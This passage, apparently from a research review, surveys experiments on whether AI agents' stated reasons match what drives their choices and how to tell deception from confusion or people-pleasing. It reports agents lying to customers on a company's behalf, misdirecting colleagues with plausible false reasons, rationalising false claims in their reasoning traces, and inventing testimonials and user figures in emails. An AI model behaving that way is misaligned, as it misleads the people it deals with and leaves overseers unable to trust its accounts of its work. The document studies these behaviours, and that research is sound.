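Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. Nothing in that process would make the explanation match the method. Other models also add using methods that schools don't teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers as points on a helix and combine two of these points to get the sum.

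Claude described a correct way to add the numbers, but not the way it had added them. The explanation would have helped a user check the answer, but the user would have learned little from it about when Claude was likely to make mistakes, because a model that estimates and recalls may fail on different sums from one that carries digits.

The same method found a closer match between Claude's written steps and its internal computation when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64. Claude internally represented the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no evidence of that calculation. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, even for short prompts. Some of the mechanisms the method finds may also be artefacts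 of the tools. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took researchers several hours, which was too slow for checking an agent's everyday explanations.

### Do choices and reports share a cause?

Anthropic had to understand how Claude adds before it could judge Claude's explanation. Atkinson and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require understanding a model's method or its explanation. They reasoned that if a model's report about a choice is grounded, the components that drive the choice should also drive the report.

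They first used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to repeat the experiment of Plunkett and colleagues, in which a model learns fictional characters' random preferences from example choices. They measured how well the planted preference weights correlated with those recovered from the model's choices (the decision score), and how well the recovered weights correlated with the ones the model reported (faithfulness).

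The largest model learned to make good choices before it learned to describe its preferences accurately. An early copy had a decision score of 0.82 but a faithfulness score of only 0.25. A copy with three times as much training scored 0.92 on decisions and 0.83 on faithfulness, although no training example had asked it to describe its preferences. An auditor who tested the early copy's choices would have found that it had learned its task, and might have trusted its description too. Similarly, a software update could change an agent's choices long before its account of them changes.

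The smaller Qwen models all reached decision scores of about 0.9, but their reports did not recover in the same way. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain. The delay also didn't appear in Google's Gemma 4 models, whose reports either became more accurate as their choices improved or stayed inaccurate. When the researchers let the large Qwen model reason before answering, even its early copies reported fairly accurately. Perhaps it could work out its preferences by imagining choices in its reasoning, but the researchers didn't test this.

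To see what had changed between the two copies, the researchers removed the newly trained weights layer by layer. The later copy responded to the removal five or six layers earlier, which suggests its preferences had moved to earlier layers. They suspect that the model's existing machinery for describing things can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough. A second experiment supports this idea. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences faithfully when they trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never produced comparably faithful reports.

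They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early copy and the other from the late copy. Every model had a decision score of at least 0.9, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the models built on the early copy and above 0.9 for those built on the late copy.

For each model, attribution patching scored how much each component mattered when the model chose and when it reported. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, which is higher when the same components matter in both tasks, averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the unfaithful models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

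Because these scores are estimates, Atkinson and colleagues checked them by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the faithful ones to recover the same share of their behaviour.

This tests grounding because the result depends on where the report comes from, not on whether it is right. The test would work even on a report in a code that nobody could read. But a false report can have high similarity. If the purchasing agent looked up its real weight on commission in order to deny it, its choice and its denial would share a cause. Similarity can also be low for a true report, since a model could have learned an accurate description separately.

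The scores also overlap too much to judge a single model reliably. Their standard deviations were 0.26 for the faithful models and 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If the scores followed normal distributions, a cut-off at 0.2 would reject about 30% of the faithful models and accept about 12% of the unfaithful ones.

A bigger problem is that all the faithful models came from one copy and all the unfaithful models from another. The difference between 0.34 and 0.08 could partly reflect how long each copy had been trained rather than how faithful the models were. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in another analysis, which compared 100 characters within the early copy. Similarity was slightly higher for characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The method is promising, but so far most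 of the evidence that it detects grounding comes from comparing models made from two different copies.

### Do models have privileged access?

Some apparent self-knowledge needs no access to the inside of a model. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from outward signs. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could infer from a sentence it had written whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is, was high or low. This was not privileged access, because a different model could infer it equally well from the same sentence.

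Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that many tests of introspection have this weakness. They require that a report depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input, and that the model represent those states as its own. They illustrate the second condition with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the model gets too large. The rule would often be right, but without any understanding of what an activation is.

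Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which a model sees sentences with labels that researchers have calculated from its activations, then predicts the labels of new sentences. A model could succeed by observing its activations or by inferring the labels from the sentences alone. To check whether the sentences were enough, they trained probes on the representation of the input before the model's layers had processed it. These probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label.

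Another experiment asked models which of two conflicting claims they relied on more, such as Paris or Rome being the capital of France. The labels again came from the models' internal activity. Probes that saw only the names of the two places, or only the names of the country and the wrong answer, matched or beat the models' published accuracy without seeing the conflict.

Lindsey's experiments with Claude are harder to explain this way. Researchers add a vector representing a concept, such as "sushi", to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The prompt is the same whether or not they add the vector, so the model can't get the answer from the text. Singh and colleagues accept that this meets their first condition, but suspect that models notice only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed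 with the concept.

Gemma 3 27B reported an injection more often when only the prompt had changed (48.5% of trials) than when there was a real injection (10.9%). It never reported one in ordinary trials, so comparing only those with the real injections would have suggested modest but genuine detection. The model had just two answers available, and "injected thought" may have been the closer description of a changed prompt, so the researchers added a third answer for a manipulated prompt. Under one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as manipulated prompts. None of the tested models reliably told the two apart.

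In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, or at none, and asked the model to identify the position. Three small models located the injection in 44–66% of trials on average, compared with 10% expected from guessing among the positions. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this accuracy, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the disturbance.

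Activation patching then showed that one or two attention heads, components that move information between positions, helped determine which position the model named. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different position, that position became the model's most common answer. The reports therefore depended on an internal state that the text didn't reveal.

These results are compatible with Ferrara's finding that models did no better than chance. For each model, Zou and colleagues chose the injection strength and layer that worked best, and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. Their study shows that some models can report an internal change under favourable conditions, not that they usually do.

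The remaining disagreement is partly about the meaning of "introspection". Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if the report is grounded and the model doesn't simply translate the change into an answer. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. A truthfulness index only has to measure whether the report depends on what drives the choice, so it can leave this question open. However, detecting an injected "sushi" falls far short of showing that a model can report why it chose Alder.

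The planted-weight experiments are closer to that question, and much of their evidence holds despite the objection. Singh and colleagues consider the work of Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The models could neither guess their random weights nor see their earlier choices. But their access to the weights is privileged only in a limited sense, because an outsider who can ask the model for many more choices can estimate the same weights by regression, as the experimenters did.

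The experiments don't establish whether the model examines its decision or recalls something it learned about its preferences. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found in faithful models makes a completely separate description less likely, though a similarity of 0.34 still allows for substantial differences. The model might also store each preference once and use it for both choosing and reporting. That wouldn't satisfy Singh and colleagues' second condition, but it would make the report grounded. An update that changed the purchasing agent's stored weight on commission would then change both its choices and its account of them.

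## Experiments that separate deception, confusion and messaging

Suppose the firm has established that commission drives the purchasing agent's choices and that the agent's remarks about quality have another source. The score of −0.93 doesn't show whether the gap is due to deception, confusion or messaging, so the firm has to find out when the gap appears and what makes it disappear. It also has to consider that the agent may have answered truthfully and the test was wrong.

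These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Question | Deception | Confusion | Messaging | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent give the real reason when asked neutrally? | Often, if it has nothing to lose | No | Usually | It may have given it all along |
| Does the gap follow incentives? | Yes, it appears when the false reason pays | No | Partly, because pleasing people often pays | Only if the incentive also changes wording that the judge misreads |
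| Does the gap change with the audience? | Yes, it shrinks when the audience can check | No | Yes, it follows what the audience likes to hear | No, but it changes with the judge |
| Whom does the false reason favour? | The agent or its principal (whoever it acts for) | Nobody in particular | Often the listener's feelings or the speaker's image | Nobody in particular |
| Does the gap survive correction? | It closes during checks and may return afterwards | The agent accepts the correction but repeats the mistake | It closes when someone asks plainly for the cause | It closes when the researcher repairs the test |

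Deception and messaging overlap, since flattering an audience often benefits the agent. Even when an agent's deviations mostly go in one direction, that doesn't prove that anyone benefits from them. For example, the poker agents that broke their own rules nearly always did so by playing more cautiously.

### Whether deception requires intent

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, defines deception behaviourally, as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The AI system need not aim to mislead anyone. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also leaves out intent, because intent is hard to establish in existing systems and may stay hard to establish in future ones. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the false beliefs must lead the receiver to act in ways that benefit the signaller.

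*Unmasking the Shadows of AI* (2024) quotes a stricter definition from Ward and colleagues, in which the deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a small game to show that the earlier test of intention, which guarantees an outcome in advance, works here too. A defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and it holds its ground either way, so the attacker stays away. If the attacker were certain never to attack, the defender would retreat when weak, so its bluff was meant to prevent an attack. The firm could test the purchasing agent in the same way by guaranteeing to keep using it whatever reason it gives. If the agent then gives commission as its reason, it had probably cited quality to protect its position.

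The choice of definition matters most for predicting what the agent will do next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have a view about what its owner believes, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. The dog deceives its owner in both cases under the behavioural definition. But developers can measure and train away a habit like flattery, whereas a system that reasons about what its evaluators believe might work around the measurement. A firm can therefore use the behavioural definition if it only wants to know whether it was misled, but it needs evidence about intent to predict whether the agent will adapt to an audit.

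*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that a single false statement is weak evidence of deception. A system could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say that it did. It would trade and not admit it a quarter of the time, even though the concealment had no connection to any advantage. Shkolnikov suggests comparing how often a system denies a trade it made, which protects the profit, with how often it confesses to a trade it never made, which gains nothing. If the system favours only the profitable falsehood, the benefit of misleading people probably influences what it says.

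This comparison works less well for reasons than for trades. A confused agent gives the most plausible reason, and "quality" is more plausible than "commission" whether or not saying it pays, so the confused agent's errors would all be in the profitable direction too. To tell confusion from deception, the firm would have to change which reason pays without changing which sounds plausible, for example by offering the agent a bonus for purchases that it justifies by price.

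The same difficulty affects *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which divides deception into an intention and a behaviour. It tests models by asking them whether one person can contact another through a chain of links. As Shkolnikov describes it, the study infers a hidden intention when a model makes more mistakes in one direction than the other, and separately compares the model's original answer with its answer to a simpler question. Contradicting the simpler answer suggests that the model had the information, but a lean towards "yes" might be a bias that serves no purpose rather than a hidden intention.

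### Checking knowledge before adding an incentive

According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent that misleads someone is deceiving them only if it privately keeps an accurate representation of the facts. MASK, by Ren and colleagues, was an early large-scale attempt to check this. It compares a model's neutral answers with what the model says under pressure. When the answer is yes or no, MASK adds two indirect questions to the neutral ones. If the answers are inconsistent, the model has no settled belief and the case doesn't count as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six forms of pressure, which include asking a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and giving it a chance to double down on a false statement it has already made.

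Lying rates for ten of the models ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Ren and colleagues then took GPT-4o out of the role it had been playing and asked it whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. Confusion is therefore a poor explanation for most of these falsehoods.

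Role-play is harder to exclude. Many tests put the model in a fictional situation that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues argue that the model may take this as an instruction to play a dishonest character, without intending to mislead a real person. They also found that some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence for the falsehood.

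*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) extends the approach from single statements to conversations. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, puts a model in charge of customer service for a company that would prefer not to pay. In one case, the customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company wants to keep the money. Before the conversation starts, the model reads the policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The benchmark keeps only the cases where the model answers correctly.

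The benchmark has 112 cases from eight areas, such as airline refunds and health insurance. The customer is owed something in 64 of them. In the other 48 a refusal is correct, which tests whether a judge model can tell a justified refusal from a lie. The judge counts a lie only if it can quote the false statement from the transcript. Each case runs under three sets of instructions. The first gives the agent a business objective but never mentions lying, the second tells it to deny the claim and invent an explanation, and the third is an honest control with no conflict of interest. The customer is another AI agent, which starts with high, medium or low trust.

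Averaged over eighteen models, agents lied in about 24–25% of the cases they had understood when they had only the business objective, and in about 69% when told to lie. The averages hide large differences, as these results with distrustful customers show:

| Model | Lied under the business objective | Lied when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 82.8% |
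| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

MiniMax and Gemini readily lied when asked to but rarely did otherwise, so a test that instructs models to lie mainly measures obedience. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lies are better evidence of deception, because it knew the customer's rights and nobody had asked it to lie. Those lies favoured the company, the agent's principal, rather than the agent itself.

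The customer's trust made almost no difference to how often agents lied, but among the 11 models that lied most, the share of lies that succeeded under the business objective rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. An agent that lied because of what the customer would believe should have lied less to someone likely to check, so these agents seem to have lied regardless of that. The comparison isn't a fair test, however, because agents were never shown the trust level directly and could only infer it from the customer's behaviour.

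KnownLieBench checks whether an agent knows a company's policy. A truthfulness index needs to check whether the agent knows its own reason, and asking neutrally may not be enough. Shkolnikov gives the example of telling a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "done". When asked later, it says 7. Researchers can repeat the game with everything before the final answer kept identical. If the answer still varies, the model had not chosen a particular number in advance. A neutral question about reasons could likewise lead an agent to make up a reason on the spot. Researchers need evidence from before the question to show that the agent knew its real reason.

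### When the real reason is confidential

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) provide that evidence in *Trilemma* by putting the real reason in messages that the agent reads before it acts. They simulate a company's Slack workspace in which AI agents divide up work on their employees' behalf. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have to split two tasks between them. The first means working with Bob, whom both avoid because of his repeated harassment and sexist comments. Each has told colleagues this in confidence. Both are also poorly prepared for the second task, so an agent that says its employee is well prepared for it is making a false claim.

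The employees' only instruction is to handle the staffing without waiting for approval. The system prompt forbids the agents from revealing or hinting at private matters. A colleague's agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking anyone who refuses a task for the actual obstacle. An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can disclose the reason, refuse to explain, or give a misleading explanation. If it gives in and takes the first task, it stays honest and discreet but fails its employee.

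Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each, which gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made at least one false claim | 41 |
| Made no false claim, but offered a true consideration as if it were the real reason | 66 |
| Did neither | 28 |

Of the 135 agents, 107 misled their colleagues, although nobody had told them to. Only 8 of the 41 agents that made false claims invented them outright. Most took something true, such as a past project, and drew a conclusion that contradicted what they had read elsewhere. Some of the misdirecting agents admitted that their employee was unprepared and presented the task as a chance to learn. MASK counts explicit falsehoods but not omissions, so it would have missed all 66 misdirecting agents.

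The reasoning traces show many of these agents weighing the real reason and deciding to give another, so they were not confused at the start. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 acknowledged in the trace that the claim was false. In 18 of those 20 cases, the agent argued its doubt away before sending the message, and in 12 it ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent, for example, reasoned that calling her "strong" for the second task would contradict the evidence, then concluded that calling her strong was not a lie. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Evans and colleagues had worried that training might lead a system to believe a convenient falsehood, and something similar happened here within a single conversation.

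The number of deceivers therefore depends on the definition. Taraz and colleagues use the behavioural definition, which gives 107. Counting only those that acknowledged the false claim or the substitution in their trace leaves 86, and only 9 of these stood by the acknowledgement, for instance by calling their own message a white lie. None of these figures is the true count of intentional deceivers, since a trace may omit what drove the agent. The figure of 86 also partly reflects the method, because the judge labelled a message as misdirection only if the agent acknowledged it in the trace.

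A second experiment tests more directly whether the misleading reason depends on the motive, Alice's wish to avoid Bob. A colleague, George, asks Alice's agent for a meeting at 4pm, and Bob then proposes the same time for the first meeting about his and Alice's task. The agent can accept George's request and tell everyone that Alice is busy, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 8 of 10 runs. When Taraz and colleagues removed this motive, agents usually asked George to move his meeting. So the agents knew that George's meeting could be moved, and presented it as fixed when that helped Alice avoid Bob.

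The models that misled most in one experiment did not always do so in the other. In the main experiment, 11 of the 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, while every Kimi K3 agent made at least one. In the second, Kimi K3 rarely used George's meeting as an excuse. The difference may be partly due to the second experiment's stricter confidentiality rules, which let GPT-5.6 Sol disclose less of the truth.

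The confidentiality rules strongly affected what agents disclosed. Of all 140 agents, 71% revealed the wish to avoid Bob when confidentiality wasn't mentioned, compared with 29% under the main experiment's rule and 1% under a stricter one. The share that avoided deception fell from 38% with no rule to 20% under the main rule and 21% under the stricter one. Instructions to keep secrets made agents somewhat more misleading, but many misled people even without them.

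Telling agents never to lie on their employee's behalf didn't help. About 30 of 100 agents made false claims whether or not they had the instruction. The number who did so without acknowledging it in the trace rose from 9 without the instruction to 16 with it. The difference is small, but it suggests that a trace with no acknowledgement of a false claim isn't necessarily a sign of greater honesty.

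Most of these agents come closest to deception by the table's tests, because they had the real reason, the false one served their principal, and they gave it when it was useful. Their answers also involve some messaging, since they chose professional-sounding reasons for a professional setting. All the results come from one scenario, and some models suspected a test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents deceive elsewhere. The scenario is also unusually sympathetic, as many people would give a vague excuse to avoid exposing a colleague's account of harassment.

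### Mistakes that nobody profits from

Confusion closely resembles what neurologists call confabulation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give fluent, confident and false explanations of their own behaviour. They believe what they say, so they aren't lying. The paper suggests that language models may do something structurally similar, since a model asked to explain its behaviour produces probable text whether or not it has access to the cause.

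*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked for confabulation in 2,763 responses where a model had followed a misleading suggestion in its prompt. When the suggestion placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick claimed to have found a village of that name in Nebraska. It invented similar facts in about 9% of such responses, after a correction for false alarms. The initial estimates for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini were between 5% and 7%. The models had nothing obvious to gain by supporting a wrong answer with invented facts, but they may have been trying to agree with the prompt, which would make the invention partly messaging.

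Correcting an agent is a useful test only if researchers look at what it does afterwards. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models misjudged writers' ages and explained themselves after learning the right answer. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using words such as "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 sessions, yet the bias affected its judgements more than any other model's. An apology from the purchasing agent would therefore be weak evidence that it now understood its choices. The firm should give it new purchases and check whether its explanations improve.

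Some confusion may be temporary, as when the Qwen model learned to make good choices before it could report its preferences. Repeating the test after more training would distinguish temporary confusion from a permanent lack of access to its preferences.

### Cheap talk

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a theory of how much someone with a stake in the outcome will reveal when their message has no direct effect on their payoff and nobody can verify it. Suppose a supplier's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The purchasing agent knows the number and the firm doesn't. The firm wants to rate the supplier at its true quality, but the agent wants a rating higher by b, because better ratings bring more orders and more commission.

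If the firm believed every number, the agent would add b. The firm would learn to subtract b, the agent would add more, and exact numbers would stop being credible. What can survive is a vague statement that places quality in one of N intervals. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, and the lowest has length

(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) ÷ N

The largest N that keeps this length positive gives the most informative outcome. With b = 0.12, that N is 2, and the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 ("low") and from 0.26 to 1 ("high"). The firm chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". The boundary holds because, for a supplier at exactly 0.26, the agent would like a rating of 0.38, which is equally far from 0.13 and 0.63, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It prefers "low" for suppliers below 0.26 and "high" for those above.

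In this outcome the agent says nothing false but leaves out most of what it knows. The theory gives a reason to expect agents to explain themselves more vaguely the more their interests conflict with their listeners'.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the agent's position and collected 39,569 messages. The models instead reported the true number plus their bias. With no bias they reported the truth exactly, and with a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the truth plus 0.01. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the models' messages averaged 0.82 at the largest bias, compared with 0.18 for the theory's most informative outcome. These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which often ignored the required format.

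The gap between report and truth follows the incentive precisely, which suggests deception according to the table's second row. But whether the report misleads depends on what the firm knows. A firm that knew the agent's bias could subtract it and recover the exact quality, while one that didn't would overrate every supplier by 0.12. The models may also have been recommending a rating rather than describing the supplier. This would explain why it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

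Some of the models could have sent vaguer messages. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the theory predicts, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Older models without extended reasoning almost never did. But this lowered the models' own payoffs in 29 of 32 comparisons, because the simulated listener had already learned to decode their messages. The experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness raised their payoffs.

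### Indifference to truth

A speaker can also say whatever suits the occasion without caring whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, built an index to measure it. For each of many statements they record the probability p that the model gives to its being true, and whether the model claims that it is true. The index is

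BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim:

r = (mean p when it claims "true" − mean p when it claims "false") ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. Suppose the purchasing agent gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements about Alder:

| Statements the agent claims are true | r | Index |
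|---|---|---|
| The two it believes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The two it disbelieves | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first and the last | 0 | 1 |
| The first three | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A sincere speaker and a consistent liar both get a low index, because what they say depends on what they believe, and the sign of r distinguishes them. A sincere speaker who is mistaken also scores low. The index therefore matches the distinction between confusion, deception and messaging fairly well, but it can misclassify a selective liar. The agent in the last row tells one profitable lie and is otherwise honest, yet it scores as about one-third indifferent. If it claimed that all four statements were true, the index would be undefined.

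Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Llama 3 8B also became more likely to say that a product had the feature the user wanted. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it knew that the product lacked the feature. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models still knew the truth but had become less committed to reporting it.

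That fits messaging, since the claims moved towards what shoppers hoped to hear. It would also count as deception under the behavioural definition, because the false claims promoted sales satisfaction rather than truth. The models are old and were trained to please users immediately, so the effect may differ in size in current assistants. Statements that were true but misleading harmed shoppers' decisions nearly twice as much after the training as before it. This probably matters beyond this experiment, because a check for false sentences would miss a growing part of the problem.

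In another experiment, Liang and colleagues told larger models to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests. The rate of unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The purchasing agent is in a similar position when it represents both the firm and a supplier who pays it.

### Informing and pleasing

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, apply the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning to speech. They infer what a speaker is trying to achieve from the words it chooses. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the speaker then picks one of eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The value of each description is a weighted sum:

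value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × image

Information measures how well a listener could work out the rating from the description. Kindness measures how good the description makes the cake seem. Image measures how well the speaker conveys the balance of honesty and kindness it wants the listener to see. The probability that the speaker chooses a description rises exponentially with the description's value, as in the formula for choices among suppliers.

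People who want to be both informative and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which protects the baker's feelings and still conveys some information. Murthy and colleagues fitted the same equation to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Prompts that asked for informative or kind replies changed the weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same goals change people's weights. Without such a prompt, replies from versions that reasoned before answering conveyed more concern with being informative than replies from versions that did not reason first.

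When prompted to make people feel good, the models put less weight on information and more on image, but little on kindness itself. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this combination as a sign of sycophancy, because the speaker seems to care about the listener more than its choices show. A simple measure of politeness could not have distinguished the appearance of kindness from the weight the models put on it.

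Researchers could run a similar experiment by asking the purchasing agent to justify the same purchase to an auditor, a supplier and a new colleague. If the weights changed with the listener while its purchases stayed the same, messaging would be a more likely explanation. The method depends on a short list of possible replies and on guessing the right goals in advance. If the agent is also trying to avoid legal liability, a model with only these three goals will attribute its caution to one of them.

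### When the test is wrong

Measurement error can look like any of the other explanations. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found this after telling models how many intervals to expect. Their original program took the first number in each message as the value, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51. GPT-5.5 had stated the theory's seven intervals almost perfectly in 80% of one set of messages, but the program reported only two intervals and very little information. The researchers had fixed the method in advance, and its calculations were consistent. They found the mistake by reading the messages and scoring them directly, which is a sensible check for any index that relies on a decoder or a judge.

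Judges often make smaller errors. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. Errors at this rate could account for much of a low measured lying rate. Human judgments aren't always more reliable. In one of Liang and colleagues' checks, human raters agreed only slightly more than chance about which replies contained misleading rhetoric.

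A model that strongly favours the truthful answer may still occasionally give a false one by chance, because language models usually pick each word fragment at random, according to its probability. Shkolnikov recommends looking at the probabilities rather than a single reply. A firm without access to the probabilities can ask the same question many times.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much each finding should change the firm's mind. Multiply the initial probability of each explanation by the chance that it would produce the finding, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%. In this invented example, the firm has already ruled out measurement error:

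| | Deception | Confusion | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of a gap | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability after finding a gap | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| Chance that the gap appears only under an incentive | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability after finding this too | 35% | 18% | 47% |

For the first finding, the products for deception, confusion and messaging are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.24. They add up to 0.69, so the probability of deception is 0.09 ÷ 0.69, or 13%. The gap alone hardly helps distinguish the explanations, because all of them make a gap likely. The incentive test is much more informative, since deception is eight times as likely as confusion to produce its result. If the gap had persisted without an incentive, the probabilities would instead have been about 4% for deception, 67% for confusion and 30% for messaging.

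The initial probabilities should depend on which model the agent runs on. Given the two models' results on KnownLieBench, a firm using DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more reason to suspect deception than one using GPT-5.5. The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent under each explanation, so two tests that use nearly the same prompt should count for less than two separate pieces of evidence.

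Suppose that the agent then names commission when asked neutrally, and that the chance of this answer is 0.7 under deception, 0.05 under confusion and 0.7 under messaging. The probability of confusion falls to about 2%, but deception and messaging stay in the same proportion as before, at 42% and 56%. To separate those two, the firm needs a test whose likely result differs between them, such as changing what the audience likes to hear while keeping the agent's commission the same.

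## Observations of agents in use

In the experiments so far, researchers planted an objective in the agent or changed one factor at a time to check its stated reasons. A firm that uses an agent to buy things has only the agent's purchases, its explanation of them and perhaps a log of its actions.

Researchers can check in the log whether the purchasing agent compared quotes from five suppliers, as it claims, but not whether it chose Alder for its quality. Most studies of agents in use therefore measure whether agents describe their actions and results accurately, and look for indirect evidence of the agents' reasons. Unlike most experiments, these studies cover work that lasts hours or weeks, messages that reach real people, and explanations that agents give without being asked.

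### False claims in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI models share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, such as reducing global poverty. Each model has its own computer and internet access. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reviews what these agents told people, after the project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours.

Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the models had invented most of the addresses. Tekofsky compared the emails with the replies the agents had received, their saved memories and their reasoning traces.

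One false claim began when Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread a charity's refusal. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, then told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Tens of emails later, Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's memory, which was included in its every prompt, contained both the refusal and Sonnet's claim.

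The agents wrote emails about a puzzle game they had made, and no such misreading explains the false claims in them. Most of the models were accurate at first but began inventing things after about five to ten emails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and user numbers, and in its trace it described the numbers only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

Tekofsky found many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which an agent stated in its trace that it intended to lie and then did so. Tekofsky therefore doesn't call the falsehoods lies, and suggests that the models held contradictory beliefs without noticing.

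The lack of a stated intent to deceive is weak evidence that the agents had none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace gives the purpose of the numbers but not whether they were real, and a model could write that whether or not it knew they were false. The falsehoods helped the agents, but that doesn't prove intent either, because favourable claims are also the plausible ones in a promotional email.

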